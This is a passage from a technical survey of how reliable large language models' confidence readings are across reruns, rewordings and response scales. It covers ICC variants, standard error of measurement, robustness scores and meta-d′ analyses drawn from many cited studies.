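Correlating the readings from two wordings would be simpler, but it can miss disagreement between them. Suppose three answers get readings of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 under one wording and 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 under another. The Pearson correlation is exactly 1, although the readings differ by 0.2 on every answer. Pearson's formula subtracts the mean of each wording's readings and divides by their standard deviation, so adding a constant to one wording's readings or multiplying them by a positive constant doesn't change the correlation.

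ICCs come in two versions that treat such a shift differently. *Consistency* ignores differences between the column averages, and *absolute agreement* counts them as error. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), which compared human and model judges, gives the formulas for $n$ responses and $k$ judges:

$$\text{ICC}(C,1) = \frac{MS_R - MS_E}{MS_R + (k-1)MS_E}$$

$$\text{ICC}(A,1) = \frac{MS_R - MS_E}{MS_R + (k-1)MS_E + \frac{k}{n}(MS_C - MS_E)}$$

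$MS_R$ is the mean square for answers (rows), $MS_C$ is the mean square for wordings (columns), and $MS_E$ is the residual mean square. In the three-answer example these are 0.02, 0.06 and 0, so consistency is 1 and absolute agreement is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.04) = 0.33.

Adding a constant to all of one wording's readings leaves the consistency ICC unchanged, but stretching them can change it. The mental-health study's description of this version as insensitive to "affine shifts" is therefore too broad, because the term covers both changes. If one wording gives 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 while another gives 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the Pearson correlation is 1 but the consistency ICC is 0.8.

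Generalizability theory makes the same distinction under different names. Its *generalizability coefficient* uses relative error, which leaves out the wording component, and its *dependability coefficient* uses absolute error, which includes it. The two are equal in the main example because the wording component is 0. If that component were 0.010 (a standard deviation of 0.1 across the wordings' averages), one reading would have a generalizability coefficient of 0.75 and a dependability coefficient of 0.030 / 0.050 = 0.60.

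Absolute agreement is the right version for calibration because a wording that adds 0.1 to every reading can change the ECE. That shift doesn't change the order of the answers, so consistency is enough when AUROC is the only score of interest and all the ranked readings come from the same wording.

### The coefficient and the size of the error

A reliability of 0.75 doesn't say how far a reading is likely to be from its mean. The *standard error of measurement* (SEM) does. It is the standard deviation of the errors, and it follows from the standard deviation of the readings, $\sigma_X$, and their reliability:

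$$\text{SEM} = \sigma_X\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

Total variance in the main example is 0.040, so $\sigma_X$ is 0.2 and the SEM of one reading is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. Averaging four runs of one wording lowers the SEM to 0.084, and averaging four wordings lowers it to 0.05. The SEM is on the same scale as the confidence scores, so if two answers score 0.80 and 0.70, an SEM of 0.10 means that another reading might well reverse their order.

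Lee and Harris point out that reliability coefficients are sensitive to the group being measured, whereas the SEM is relatively insensitive to it. This is because the coefficient compares the error with the spread of the mean readings. When a model gives nearly the same confidence to everything, even tiny errors are large relative to that spread.

| Standard deviation of mean readings | SEM | Reliability |
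|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

In the middle row, the readings are rarely off by more than 0.04, yet the coefficient is very low. The bottom row has errors five times as large and a coefficient that most researchers would call excellent. The middle row is a realistic case for models whose stated confidence clusters near the top of the scale. Its coefficient is correctly low because one reading can't reliably tell those answers apart, but this doesn't mean that the confidence varies a lot between readings.

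*Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) reports such a case. Gemini 2.5 Pro twice rated 57 medical treatment plans as low, medium or high on several criteria. Its two ratings of risk level matched on 88% of the plans, but the ICC was only 0.16, because 52 of the 57 plans were in the high-risk category. Its ratings of agreement with medical guidelines matched slightly less often, on 84% of the plans, but had an ICC of 0.83.

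The opposite mistake is to read a higher ICC as a smaller error. Mustahsan and colleagues ran AI agents repeatedly on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that call for reasoning and tools. On its 26 hardest questions, GPT-4o with search was right 6.6% of the time and had an ICC of 0.304, while GPT-5 with search was right 44.2% of the time and had an ICC of 0.629. They concluded that GPT-5 was much more consistent. But a right-or-wrong result with success rate $p$ has a total variance of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.062 for GPT-4o and 0.247 for GPT-5. Multiplying this by 1 minus the ICC gives the variance due to reruns, about 0.043 for GPT-4o and 0.092 for GPT-5. GPT-5's results on a given question therefore had about twice the variance. Its ICC was higher because its success rate differed much more from question to question. The paper's own advice to report within-question variance next to the ICC is sound,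 because the two measures disagree here about which model is more consistent.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports both the intraclass correlation (ICC) and the spread of repeated scores. Two models scored answers to 29 questions 50 times each, with ICCs of 0.77 for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.58 for GPT-4o mini. Repeated scores of the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.60 points, so a single score has a 95% margin of error of about ±1.2 points.

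### Errors that depend on the level of confidence

A single SEM also averages over answers whose errors may differ greatly. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Llama 2 models for the probabilities of future events, such as a rainy day in England in 2025. They sent each prompt five times at temperature 1. The readings varied most when their average was near 0.5 and least when it was near 0 or 1, a pattern that psychologists have also found in people.

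They suggest an explanation from a theory of human judgment, in which each judgment combines a small sample of evidence with a prior belief. If the underlying probability is $\theta$, the sample has $N$ draws and $\beta$ sets the strength of the prior, the variance of repeated judgments is

$$\frac{N}{(N+2\beta)^2}\,\theta(1-\theta)$$

This is largest at $\theta = 0.5$ and falls to zero at both ends. A rival theory that adds plain noise to the judgments fits the data about as well, and all four models are old. However, part of the pattern must hold for any model because the scale is bounded. Readings between 0 and 1 that average $m$ can't have a variance above $m(1-m)$, so their standard deviation can reach 0.5 at an average of 0.5 but can't exceed 0.10 at an average of 0.99.

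An overall SEM of 0.10 could therefore come from a set in which half the answers have an SEM of 0.02 and the other half 0.14, since the squared SEMs, 0.0004 and 0.0196, average 0.010, which is the square of 0.10. The overall figure would be too high for the first half and too low for the second. Lee and Harris argue that test developers pay too little attention to the *conditional* standard error of measurement, which gives the error at each score level.

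Sorting answers by the average of the same readings used to estimate their error makes the top confidence group look too stable. Suppose an answer's confidence reading is 1.0 on three-quarters of runs and 0.6 on the rest. Two runs will both give 1.0 with probability 0.56, which puts the answer in that group with an apparent error of zero. With four wordings, an evaluator can avoid this by sorting the answers on their readings under two of the wordings and estimating the error from the other two.

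### Too few wordings and missing intervals

All these figures are estimates, and the number of wordings often limits their precision more than the number of answers does. Four wordings give only three independent comparisons of wording averages. If those averages had a standard deviation of 0.10, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation across all wordings would run from about 0.06 to 0.37, assuming a normal distribution and no other noise. Ten wordings would narrow it to between 0.07 and 0.18. With two wordings, the upper limit would be above 3, which is uninformative on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding answers doesn't narrow these intervals. *Ask Which, Not How Good* makes a parallel point about benchmarks that use models as judges, where only adding judges, not test items, reduces the error from judges' differing views of particular systems.

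For the ICC itself, Liu and colleagues give an interval that needs only the estimate $r$, the number of items $N$ and the number of readings per item $k$. It transforms the estimate to

$$Z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+(k-1)r}{1-r}$$

adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, and transforms the limits back. With two readings per item, the standard error of $Z$ is $1/\sqrt{N-1.5}$. An ICC of 0.75 from 30 answers has an interval of 0.54 to 0.87, and from 200 answers 0.68 to 0.80. Many researchers call 0.75 or more "good" reliability, but neither sample would rule out a value below that line. When Liu and colleagues rechecked brain-imaging articles that had drawn conclusions from ICCs, only two of eleven had drawn clearly valid ones throughout.

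This interval treats an answer's repeats as interchangeable. For a crossed table, an evaluator can use the bootstrap, which recomputes the coefficient on many random resamples of the answers, keeping all the readings of an answer together. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* used 2,000 resamples for a related agreement measure and noted that the intervals apply only to its three annotators. Similarly, resampling answers does not show how the coefficient would change with other wordings. Intervals can be very wide when there are few units to resample. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which had just five models to resample, a generalizability coefficient of 0.251 had an interval from 0.000 to 0.879.

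No standard number of repeats suits every study. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, analysed how many brands models name when people ask for recommendations. The average of five runs had a reliability of 0.96 across 250 different questions but 0.27, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.52, across five versions of one question. An earlier version of the paper recommended fixed numbers of runs, but these turned out to be based on synthetic data. The correction withdrew them and recommends a pilot instead. To reach a reliability of 0.80, the number of repeats should be four times the error variance divided by the between-item variance. In the main example that is 4 × 0.010 / 0.030 = 1.3, so two wordings would be enough.

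Only part of the evaluation needs repeated readings. Mustahsan and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of calls, an average over questions is most precise when the calls cover as many different questions as possible. Single readings are therefore better for estimating an overall score, but estimating the variance components requires repeats. An evaluator with 4,000 calls could use 1,600 for the crossed table and the remaining 2,400 for single readings of further answers. The 200 answers in the table should be a random sample of the full set, because a hand-picked group with an unusually wide or narrow spread of confidence would give a coefficient that doesn't apply to the rest.

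## How much confidence moves when a question is rerun or reworded

Some models return exactly the same confidence when a question is rerun, while others almost never do. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) ran 1,273 questions three times on each of 13 models and compared the probabilities each model gave to the four options. Four models returned identical probabilities in all three runs on every question they completed, while Solar Decide Flash did not do so on any question.

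A model called JEV fell in between. The probability of its chosen answer stayed the same in all three runs on 45% of questions, and the average change between two runs was about 0.0145. Excluding those unchanged questions, the average change was about 0.026. JEV chose the same option all three times on 98% of questions, so switching answers explains little of the change. The comparison used probabilities at the precision each service returned, so a service that rounds heavily will look more repeatable than one that doesn't. Returning stored replies would also make a service look more repeatable.

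Longer procedures leave more room for variation. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) tested a system that forecasts events by listing relevant factors and estimating how strongly each one favours the event. When each question was rerun five times from scratch, the standard deviation of its forecasts averaged 0.041 with GPT-5.4 and 0.039 with GPT-5.4-mini, and was below 0.10 on 94–96% of questions. These reruns repeated more of the process than asking again about a saved answer would, since only the question stayed fixed and the system could list different factors each time.

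Reading the model's token probabilities removes much of the randomness. The system in *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) averages all the numbers the model might have stated, weighted by their probabilities. Its forecasts stayed within 1% of one another across runs.

### What temperature zero does and doesn't fix

Hosted models often give different outputs when a question is rerun at temperature 0, even though the software always picks the most probable next token. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) names two causes. Services process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can change how the arithmetic rounds. Some models also route each token through only a few of their many component networks, and that routing can vary between runs.

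These differences are tiny, so they matter mainly when two tokens are almost equally probable. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation, describes the variation left at temperature 0 as limited to the few items on which two options are nearly tied. If the tie is between "0.9" and "0.8" as the stated confidence, a rounding difference could change the reading by 0.1. Reasoning models write a long text before they answer, so an early difference has more text over which to grow.

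Temperature 0 can also change the mean reading. Suppose a model at temperature 1 states 0.95 with probability 0.6 and 0.75 with probability 0.4. Its readings have a mean of 0.87 and a standard deviation of about 0.10. At temperature 0, it states 0.95 every time, which removes the noise but raises the mean by 0.08. Neither the reliability nor the calibration measured at temperature 0 would apply to a product that runs at temperature 1.

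### The missing coefficient

These figures are not reliability coefficients, which also require the spread of mean readings across items. No study appears to have published a coefficient for stated confidence in fixed answers across reruns of the same prompt. The closest figure comes from *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), which requested a numerical forecast three times with the same input for each of 6,075 survey responses. About 96% of the total variance was between survey responses, so the reliability of a single call was about 0.96. However, these were forecasts rather than confidence in an answer, and stated confidence often bunches near the top of the scale, which would lower the coefficient.

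In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) ran 94 diagnostic cases 20 times each through four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and collected a confidence percentage each time. They measured repeatability with Fleiss' kappa, which was between 0.73 and 0.80. This statistic measures agreement between the diagnoses beyond chance, so it does not show how much the confidence percentages moved. The models also diagnosed each case afresh on every run, so the spread of a case's percentages would mix noise with justified differences in confidence between diagnoses.

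*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) repeated 10,000 problems in six rounds and summarised the confidence in each round. Similar averages across rounds can't show that confidence on each problem is stable. If half the problems moved from 0.9 to 0.7 and the other half from 0.7 to 0.9, the average would stay at 0.8. The physics study similarly concluded that temperature was not a meaningful source of variance because the average error in DeepSeek-V3.2's marks hardly changed between temperatures 0, 0.4 and 0.8. That is true of the average error, but individual marks could still have changed.

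A model's confidence in individual statements can change a lot with rewording even when aggregate scores stay stable. *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut, Aina and colleagues, 2024) measured the confidence of eight open-weight models, with 7 to 47 billion parameters, on about eight paraphrases of each factual statement. It used a *probe*, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations to predict whether a statement is true. For many facts the probe's confidence barely changed, but for others the standard deviation across paraphrases reached 0.5, the value when half the readings are 0 and half are 1. Yet the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well confidence separates true statements from false ones, stayed fairly stable from one set of paraphrases to another, because the individual changes largely cancelled out over thousands of statements.

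### Rewording the request for an answer

Xia and colleagues measured the movement of individual readings on a much larger scale. They used 1,000 test questions from each of four datasets and ten wordings of the instruction to answer. The models always took the most probable next token, to keep sampling noise out of the comparison. For each question, the researchers calculated the standard deviation $s_i$ of the readings whose answers matched the default one in meaning. Their *robustness* score subtracts the average from 1:

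$$\text{Robustness} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i$$

Stated confidence scored 0.986 for robustness, so the average standard deviation was only 0.014. That average can hide large swings on individual questions. When asked for the element with the symbol Ti, Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model gave equivalent answers under all ten wordings, but stated a confidence of 1 under five and 0 under the other five, a standard deviation of 0.5. If confidence varied this much on one question in 36 and not at all on the others, robustness would still be 0.986. The standard error of measurement, which squares the errors before averaging them, would be 0.083.

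The score also leaves out the questions where wording matters most. On PopQA, a dataset of questions often about obscure people and things, only 64% of wordings produced an answer equivalent to the default one, compared with 88% on TriviaQA. By the printed formula, if every rewording of a question changes the answer, only the confidence reading from the default wording is left, so the standard deviation is zero and the question is scored as perfectly robust.

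Two related measures use a single prompt and ten answers sampled at temperature 0.7. *Stability* has the same form as robustness, but uses the standard deviation of confidence within the largest group of answers that share a meaning. *Sensitivity* compares that group with the smallest group of answers that mean something else. It is the absolute difference between the average confidence gap across the two groups and the average gap within the largest one. A good method should score high on all three measures. The results below are for PopQA, averaged over models.

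| Method | ECE | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| Probability of the token "True" when the model judges the answer | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Probe on the end of the answer | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Probe on the end of the question | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Stated confidence varied least with wording and had by far the largest calibration error. It also barely varied with the answer. Across the four datasets, its sensitivity averaged 0.089 when the two groups of answers differed in correctness and 0.084 when they didn't. For the probability of "True", the figures were 0.347 and 0.231. The probe on the question can't depend on the answer, because it reads the model's activations before the answer begins. The probe on the answer sometimes gives very different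 scores to answers that mean the same thing. When Llama's 70-billion-parameter model answered a question about lenses, the probe gave "Concave lens" 0.07 and "Concave" 1.00.

Across methods and models, robustness was almost unrelated to ECE (a rank correlation of −0.10). Its correlation with AUROC was −0.33, so methods whose confidence changed least with wording tended to be worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Stability and sensitivity had a correlation of −0.80. Much of the high robustness and stability in these results therefore probably comes from methods whose output changes little whatever the input. For example, one estimator in Xia and colleagues' simulation was perfectly stable because it gave every answer the same number.

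Larger models did slightly better on the three measures, but the trend varied with the method and model family. GPT-4o's stated confidence had an average standard deviation of 0.038 (a robustness of 0.962), well above the average of 0.014 for all the models, so a large commercial model isn't necessarily steadier. Its confidence was also more sensitive to the answer than the average model's, with a sensitivity of 0.109.

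### Rewording the request for confidence

Most of the methods in that test don't ask the model for its confidence, but the stated-confidence method does, using a second instruction after the model answers. When Xia and colleagues varied this second instruction instead of the first, robustness fell from 0.986 to 0.913, and the average standard deviation rose about sixfold, from 0.014 to 0.087. Robustness fell on all four datasets.

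Their explanation is that rewording the first instruction hardly changes what the model reads when it states its confidence, because the answer usually stays the same and the request that follows it is identical. Rewording the second instruction, however, changes that request. This is plausible, and the filter strengthens the effect by removing answers that changed in meaning.

The two sets of rewordings also differ in how much they change the prompt. The ten answer instructions were close paraphrases. The seven confidence requests included three numerical scales and two lists of verbal expressions, so 0.913 reflects changes of response scale as well as wording. The scale may also have changed in the comparison of synonyms. According to the description, the "probability", "certainty" and "confidence" prompts all request a number from 0 to 1, but the printed "certainty" prompt requests one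 from 0 to 10. Readings under the numerical scales and synonyms correlated better with one another than with readings from the verbal lists. Models with up to 32 billion parameters had the most trouble, especially when the verbal expressions appeared as lettered options.

Meyer and colleagues kept 99 saved answers from each of two models fixed and varied the confidence request. They compared the original request with a paraphrase that used a scale from 0 to 100 and with a reversal that asked for the probability of being wrong.

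| Model | New request | Mean absolute change | Changed by 0.2 or more | Crossed a cutoff of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | Paraphrase | 0.084 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek Flash | Reversal | 0.043 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Paraphrase | 0.053 | 6.1% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Reversal | 0.066 | 7.1% | 6.1% |

If a product showed answers with confidence of at least 0.8 and sent the rest to a person, the paraphrase would change whether nine of DeepSeek Flash's 99 answers were shown. The 95% interval for that 9.1% runs from about 5% to 16%, and the interval for 4.0% runs from about 2% to 10%, so the differences between the rows could easily be chance. The means don't show how the changes were distributed. Under the reversal, DeepSeek Flash's confidence changed by at least 0.2 on four answers. If each had changed by 1, those four would account for 0.040 of the mean change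 of 0.043.

The comparison used one reading per wording, so the changes in confidence include run-to-run noise. DeepSeek Flash ran at temperature 0, which probably kept that noise small. The Claude Sonnet 5 service didn't accept a temperature setting, and an unknown part of the model's change in confidence could have appeared even if the original wording had been rerun.

In *Look It Up*, a study of models that can search the web, Kale (2026) reached the more reassuring conclusion that confidence is reasonably stable under a small change of wording. The test used 100 factual questions and two very similar instructions. One asked the model to rate its confidence in the answer, and the other asked it to accompany its answer with a confidence score, both between 0 and 1. The Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.88 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.85 for GPT-5 without search, and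 0.86 and 0.84 with it.

These correlations are less reassuring as measures of reliability. If both wordings are equally noisy and their errors are independent, the correlation between them equals the reliability of one reading, so 12% to 16% of the variance would be error. The correlation also doesn't capture any constant shift between the wordings. With 100 questions, a correlation of 0.85 has a 95% interval of about 0.78 to 0.90, which is too wide to rank the models or show an effect of search. Kale also describes no step that held the answers fixed, so confidence could agree more closely when the answers are identical.

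### Attributing the answer to the user or to the model

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) placed the same answer in either a user message or one of the chat model's own messages, then asked the model how confident it was in that answer. They tested six open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Each model rated all four options in turn, so most of the answers it rated were wrong.

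Confidence was higher when the answer appeared in the model's own message than when it appeared in the user's. The average increase was 0.158 for the probability of "True", 0.181 for a stated percentage and 0.268 for a choice among seven verbal levels. For GPT-5.2, the increases were 0.076, 0.112 and 0.222. The effect also appeared in mathematics problems and open-ended questions. *Sycophancy*, the tendency of models to agree with users, would have had the opposite effect.

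In the multiple-choice test, the researchers put all four options into the model's message whether or not it would have chosen them. An option's appearance there was therefore not evidence for it, as an answer the model had written itself might reasonably be. The probabilities of four mutually exclusive options should sum to 100%. Depending on the method, the average sum was 198% to 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's.

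Besides attribution, the prompts differed slightly in wording. One asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", which may explain some of the effect. The figures also average signed differences, so increases and decreases cancel, and the typical change to an individual reading was at least as large. An evaluator who always puts the answer in the same place would miss the gap, however many runs they used.

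### Why the findings differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of statistic. Two readings that differ by $d$ have a standard deviation of $d/2$ under Xia and colleagues' formula. The largest mean change in Meyer and colleagues' study, 0.084, would therefore give a high robustness of 0.958, even though that rewording moved one answer in eleven across the cutoff.

The spread of confidence determines how the same movement looks as a correlation. Suppose two wordings have the same average and the same standard deviation, and their differences follow a normal distribution. A mean absolute change of 0.084 then corresponds to very different correlations:

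| Standard deviation of readings across answers | Mean absolute change | Robustness | Correlation between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.084 | 0.958 | 0.45 |
| 0.20 | 0.084 | 0.958 | 0.86 |
| 0.30 | 0.084 | 0.958 | 0.94 |

Real readings aren't normally distributed, but the middle row shows that Kale's correlations and Meyer and colleagues' changes could come from equally noisy confidence readings. The share of answers that cross a cutoff also depends on how many readings lie near it. If every reading were above 0.95, small changes would never move one below 0.8.

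The rewordings range from a slightly different sentence to a new scale or a new apparent author. Larger changes generally moved confidence more, although no study tested the whole range on the same answers and models. Of the two rewordings in Meyer and colleagues' data, the paraphrase moved DeepSeek Flash's confidence more, while the reversal moved Claude Sonnet 5's more.

Differences between models can be larger than any of these effects. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues moved an answer from the user's message to the model's, average stated confidence rose by 1.5 percentage points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and by 35.4 points for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3. The questions, prompts and statistic were the same, so how much one model's confidence moves doesn't reliably predict how much another's will.

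## How much confidence depends on the response scale

Rewording a confidence request usually moves a reading by less than 0.1, but switching to another response scale can produce readings almost unrelated to the old ones. The clearest evidence comes from *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, a preregistered audit. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and pass marks before collecting data, then tested five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on three factual and three mathematical question sets of 500 questions each. The models expressed confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and through the answer-or-pass choice with a two-point penalty for errors. Stated confidence would count as one stable property only if every pair of formats had a rank correlation of at least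 0.60.

| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | 0.126 |
| Number and answer-or-pass | −0.069 |
| Label and answer-or-pass | 0.247 |

The audit's abstract attributes this to "slightly different" prompt templates, but "slightly" understates the change. The templates differ in how many replies are possible, whether those replies are numbers or words, and, for answer-or-pass, the task itself.

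The models' stated confidence hardly varied. Of 15,000 replies on the 0–100 scale, 13,121 were 90 or higher, yet the models passed on 26.8% of those questions. Passing makes sense only when the chance of being right is below two-thirds, so either the stated confidence didn't represent a probability, or the models didn't base their choice on it.

This crowding also made the pass mark hard to reach. If the numbers were split only into "90 or higher" and "below 90", and the models skipped every question in the lower group, the correlation between group and skipping would still be only about 0.50, because the models also skipped 26.8% of the upper group. Differences between 90 and 100 could raise that limit, but the limit doesn't explain a correlation of −0.069.

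### Random error or a different quantity

Low agreement between formats could mean that each one is noisy, or that they measure different things. Test theory relates the two explanations. If the errors in two formats are independent, the correlation between single readings is

$$r_{\text{readings}} = r_{\text{means}}\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_2}$$

where $r_{\text{means}}$ is the correlation between the formats' mean readings, and $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the reliabilities of one reading in each. The formula is for Pearson correlations, but noise affects rank correlations in much the same way. If number and label measured exactly the same thing, $r_{\text{means}}$ would be 1, and a correlation of 0.126 would require reliabilities of about 0.126 each.

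The audit doesn't report reliabilities from repeated readings, but a rerun of another model gives a rough idea of them. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) ran GLM-5 twice, three months apart, on the same 598 multiple-choice questions with the same 0–100 prompt. Confidence correlated at 0.71 between the two runs, and correctness agreed on 98.5% of questions. If each Qwen format also had a reliability of 0.71, correcting for noise would raise the correlation between number and label only from 0.126 to 0.18, and the one between label and answer-or-pass from 0.247 to 0.35.

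Independent random error shrinks a correlation towards zero but can't change its sign. The 95% interval for the correlation between number and answer-or-pass runs from −0.111 to −0.030, so the slight reversal probably has some other cause.

A decision to answer may depend on caution as well as confidence. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, gave four larger models multiple-choice questions. In separate calls, each model rated its confidence in the saved answer and decided whether to show that answer to a user or abstain. The models abstained on 6% to 83% of questions, depending on the model and question set. Confidence on a ten-label scale predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.05 to 0.26 higher.

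That gap alone doesn't prove that confidence measures something other than the chance of being right. If a model abstains whenever its confidence falls below a cutoff, confidence will predict abstention very well whatever it is based on. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that calibrated token probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted abstention but was close to chance at predicting correctness. This supports the idea of a separate willingness to commit, provided token probabilities capture most of the model's evidence about its answer.

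Formats don't always disagree this badly. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models rate their own work from 1 to 10 on confidence, effort, ability and four other dimensions. When ten matching phrases replaced the numbers, the two sets of ratings agreed strongly, and more so in larger models. This may be because replacing ten numbers with ten phrases is a much smaller change than going from 101 numbers to five labels or a bet. Model size may also matter, since the largest Qwen model in the audit had only 7 billion parameters.

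A comparison across 20 models suggests that size isn't the whole explanation. In the atlas, models whose 0–100 confidence better separated right from wrong answers did not tend to be better at separating them on another test, where they kept or withdrew answers and bet on them (correlation 0.00). DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its correct answers on that test, yet its 0–100 confidence had an AUROC of 0.769. The two tests differed in their questions as well as their response formats, so either could have contributed to the mismatch.

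### Lower ECE with half the resolution

The Qwen audit also compared stated confidence with a probe on the model's activations and with agreement among ten sampled answers per question, using the 842 questions for which all three signals were available. Stated confidence here means the five labels, converted to fixed probabilities and then recalibrated. The models got 28% of the 842 questions right.

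| Signal | ECE (10 bins) | Calibration term | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Sampling agreement had a lower Brier score than stated confidence, which would be the better choice on ECE alone. Its resolution was twice as high, a gain of 0.032 that outweighed a loss of about 0.006 on the calibration term. Recalibration had moved stated confidence close to the models' overall accuracy, and in nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, stated confidence never rose above 0.50. This keeps the calibration error small but separates few right answers from wrong ones.

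Even the resolution of 0.032 probably overstates how informative the labels are. The researchers recalibrated each combination of model and question set separately, which brings in information about how hard each set was. Using a set's accuracy as the confidence for every answer in it would also produce some resolution, without distinguishing between answers within the set. Recalibration raised the correlation between stated confidence and the probe from 0.086 to 0.83, and the researchers attribute most of the rise to differences in difficulty.

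The ECE advantage is less certain than it appears in the table. In the preregistered comparison, which used larger groups of questions that differed between signals, ECEs were between 0.036 and 0.043, with no reliable difference. Sampling agreement also takes about ten times as much compute.

### Three numbers cover most replies

Larger models from other companies also use little of the 0–100 scale. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six models on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 available numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2's most common value was 95, which it gave on 42% of questions, and it was right on 85% of those.

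Dai and Wang trace this discretisation to the frequency of round numbers in training text. They tried a scale from 3 to 38, on which only 7 of the 36 whole numbers are multiples of five. Multiples of five still made up 58% to 68% of replies, and 9% to 21% of replies fell clearly outside the permitted range.

Models also adapted poorly when the bottom of the scale moved. On a scale from 60 to 100, with 60 meaning no confidence, their answers still clustered near the top. If a model outputs 90 on both this scale and a 0–100 scale, its converted confidence drops from 0.90 to (90 − 60) / 40 = 0.75 solely because of the conversion.

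### Whether a 0–20 scale works better

Dai and Wang recommend a scale from 0 to 20. They base this mainly on *meta-d′* and the *M-ratio*, two measures from signal detection theory, which studies how well an observer tells two kinds of case apart. The theory's basic measure is

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

where $H$ is the share of target cases that the observer correctly identifies, $F$ is the share of other cases mistaken for targets, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion to a z-score. In a two-choice task, $d'$ describes how well the observer does the task. Meta-d′ describes confidence on the same scale. It is the $d'$ that an ideal observer would need for its confidence to separate its right and wrong answers as well as the actual confidence does. The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by $d'$. As *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) explains, a ratio of 1 means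 that confidence uses all the information available for the judgment.

Dai and Wang use a simpler version that splits confidence at 0.9 or 0.95. Suppose 80% of a model's correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones have confidence above 0.9. Meta-d′ is then 0.842 + 0.524 = 1.366. If $d'$ is 2, the M-ratio is 1.366 / 2, or about 0.68.

| Model | M-ratio, 0–100 | M-ratio, 0–20 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
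| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.71 | 0.79 |

The improvement appeared in all seven models. It was the same size at temperatures of 0, 0.3 and 1 in the two models that Dai and Wang checked. A scale from 0 to 5 did worst for every model, so fewer steps aren't always better.

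The reason for the improvement is less clear, because some of the differences between scales could come from where the fixed cut falls on each one. "Above 0.9" covers 91 to 100 on the longest scale and 19 or 20 on the 0–20 scale, but only the top value on the 0–10 and 0–5 scales. The printed formula for $d'$ is also based on confidence in right and wrong answers, so the ratio doesn't cleanly compare confidence with ability at the task.

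A more general weakness of the M-ratio is that it can change because its denominator, $d'$, changes. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) compared one model at two levels of numerical precision on 3,000 questions in four subjects. The AUROC rankings of the subjects were the same at both levels, but the two M-ratio rankings had a correlation of zero. From the lower to the higher precision, $d'$ fell by 37% for arts and rose by 26% for science. The comparison is rough because it covers only four subjects, but when the M-ratio changes, researchers need to check whether $d'$ changed too.

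ECE also fell on the 0–20 scale, but much of the improvement depended on the choice of bins. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, ECE fell from 0.082 to 0.054 with ten bins of equal width, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 with ten bins holding equal numbers of answers. The pattern was the same for Llama 4 Maverick.

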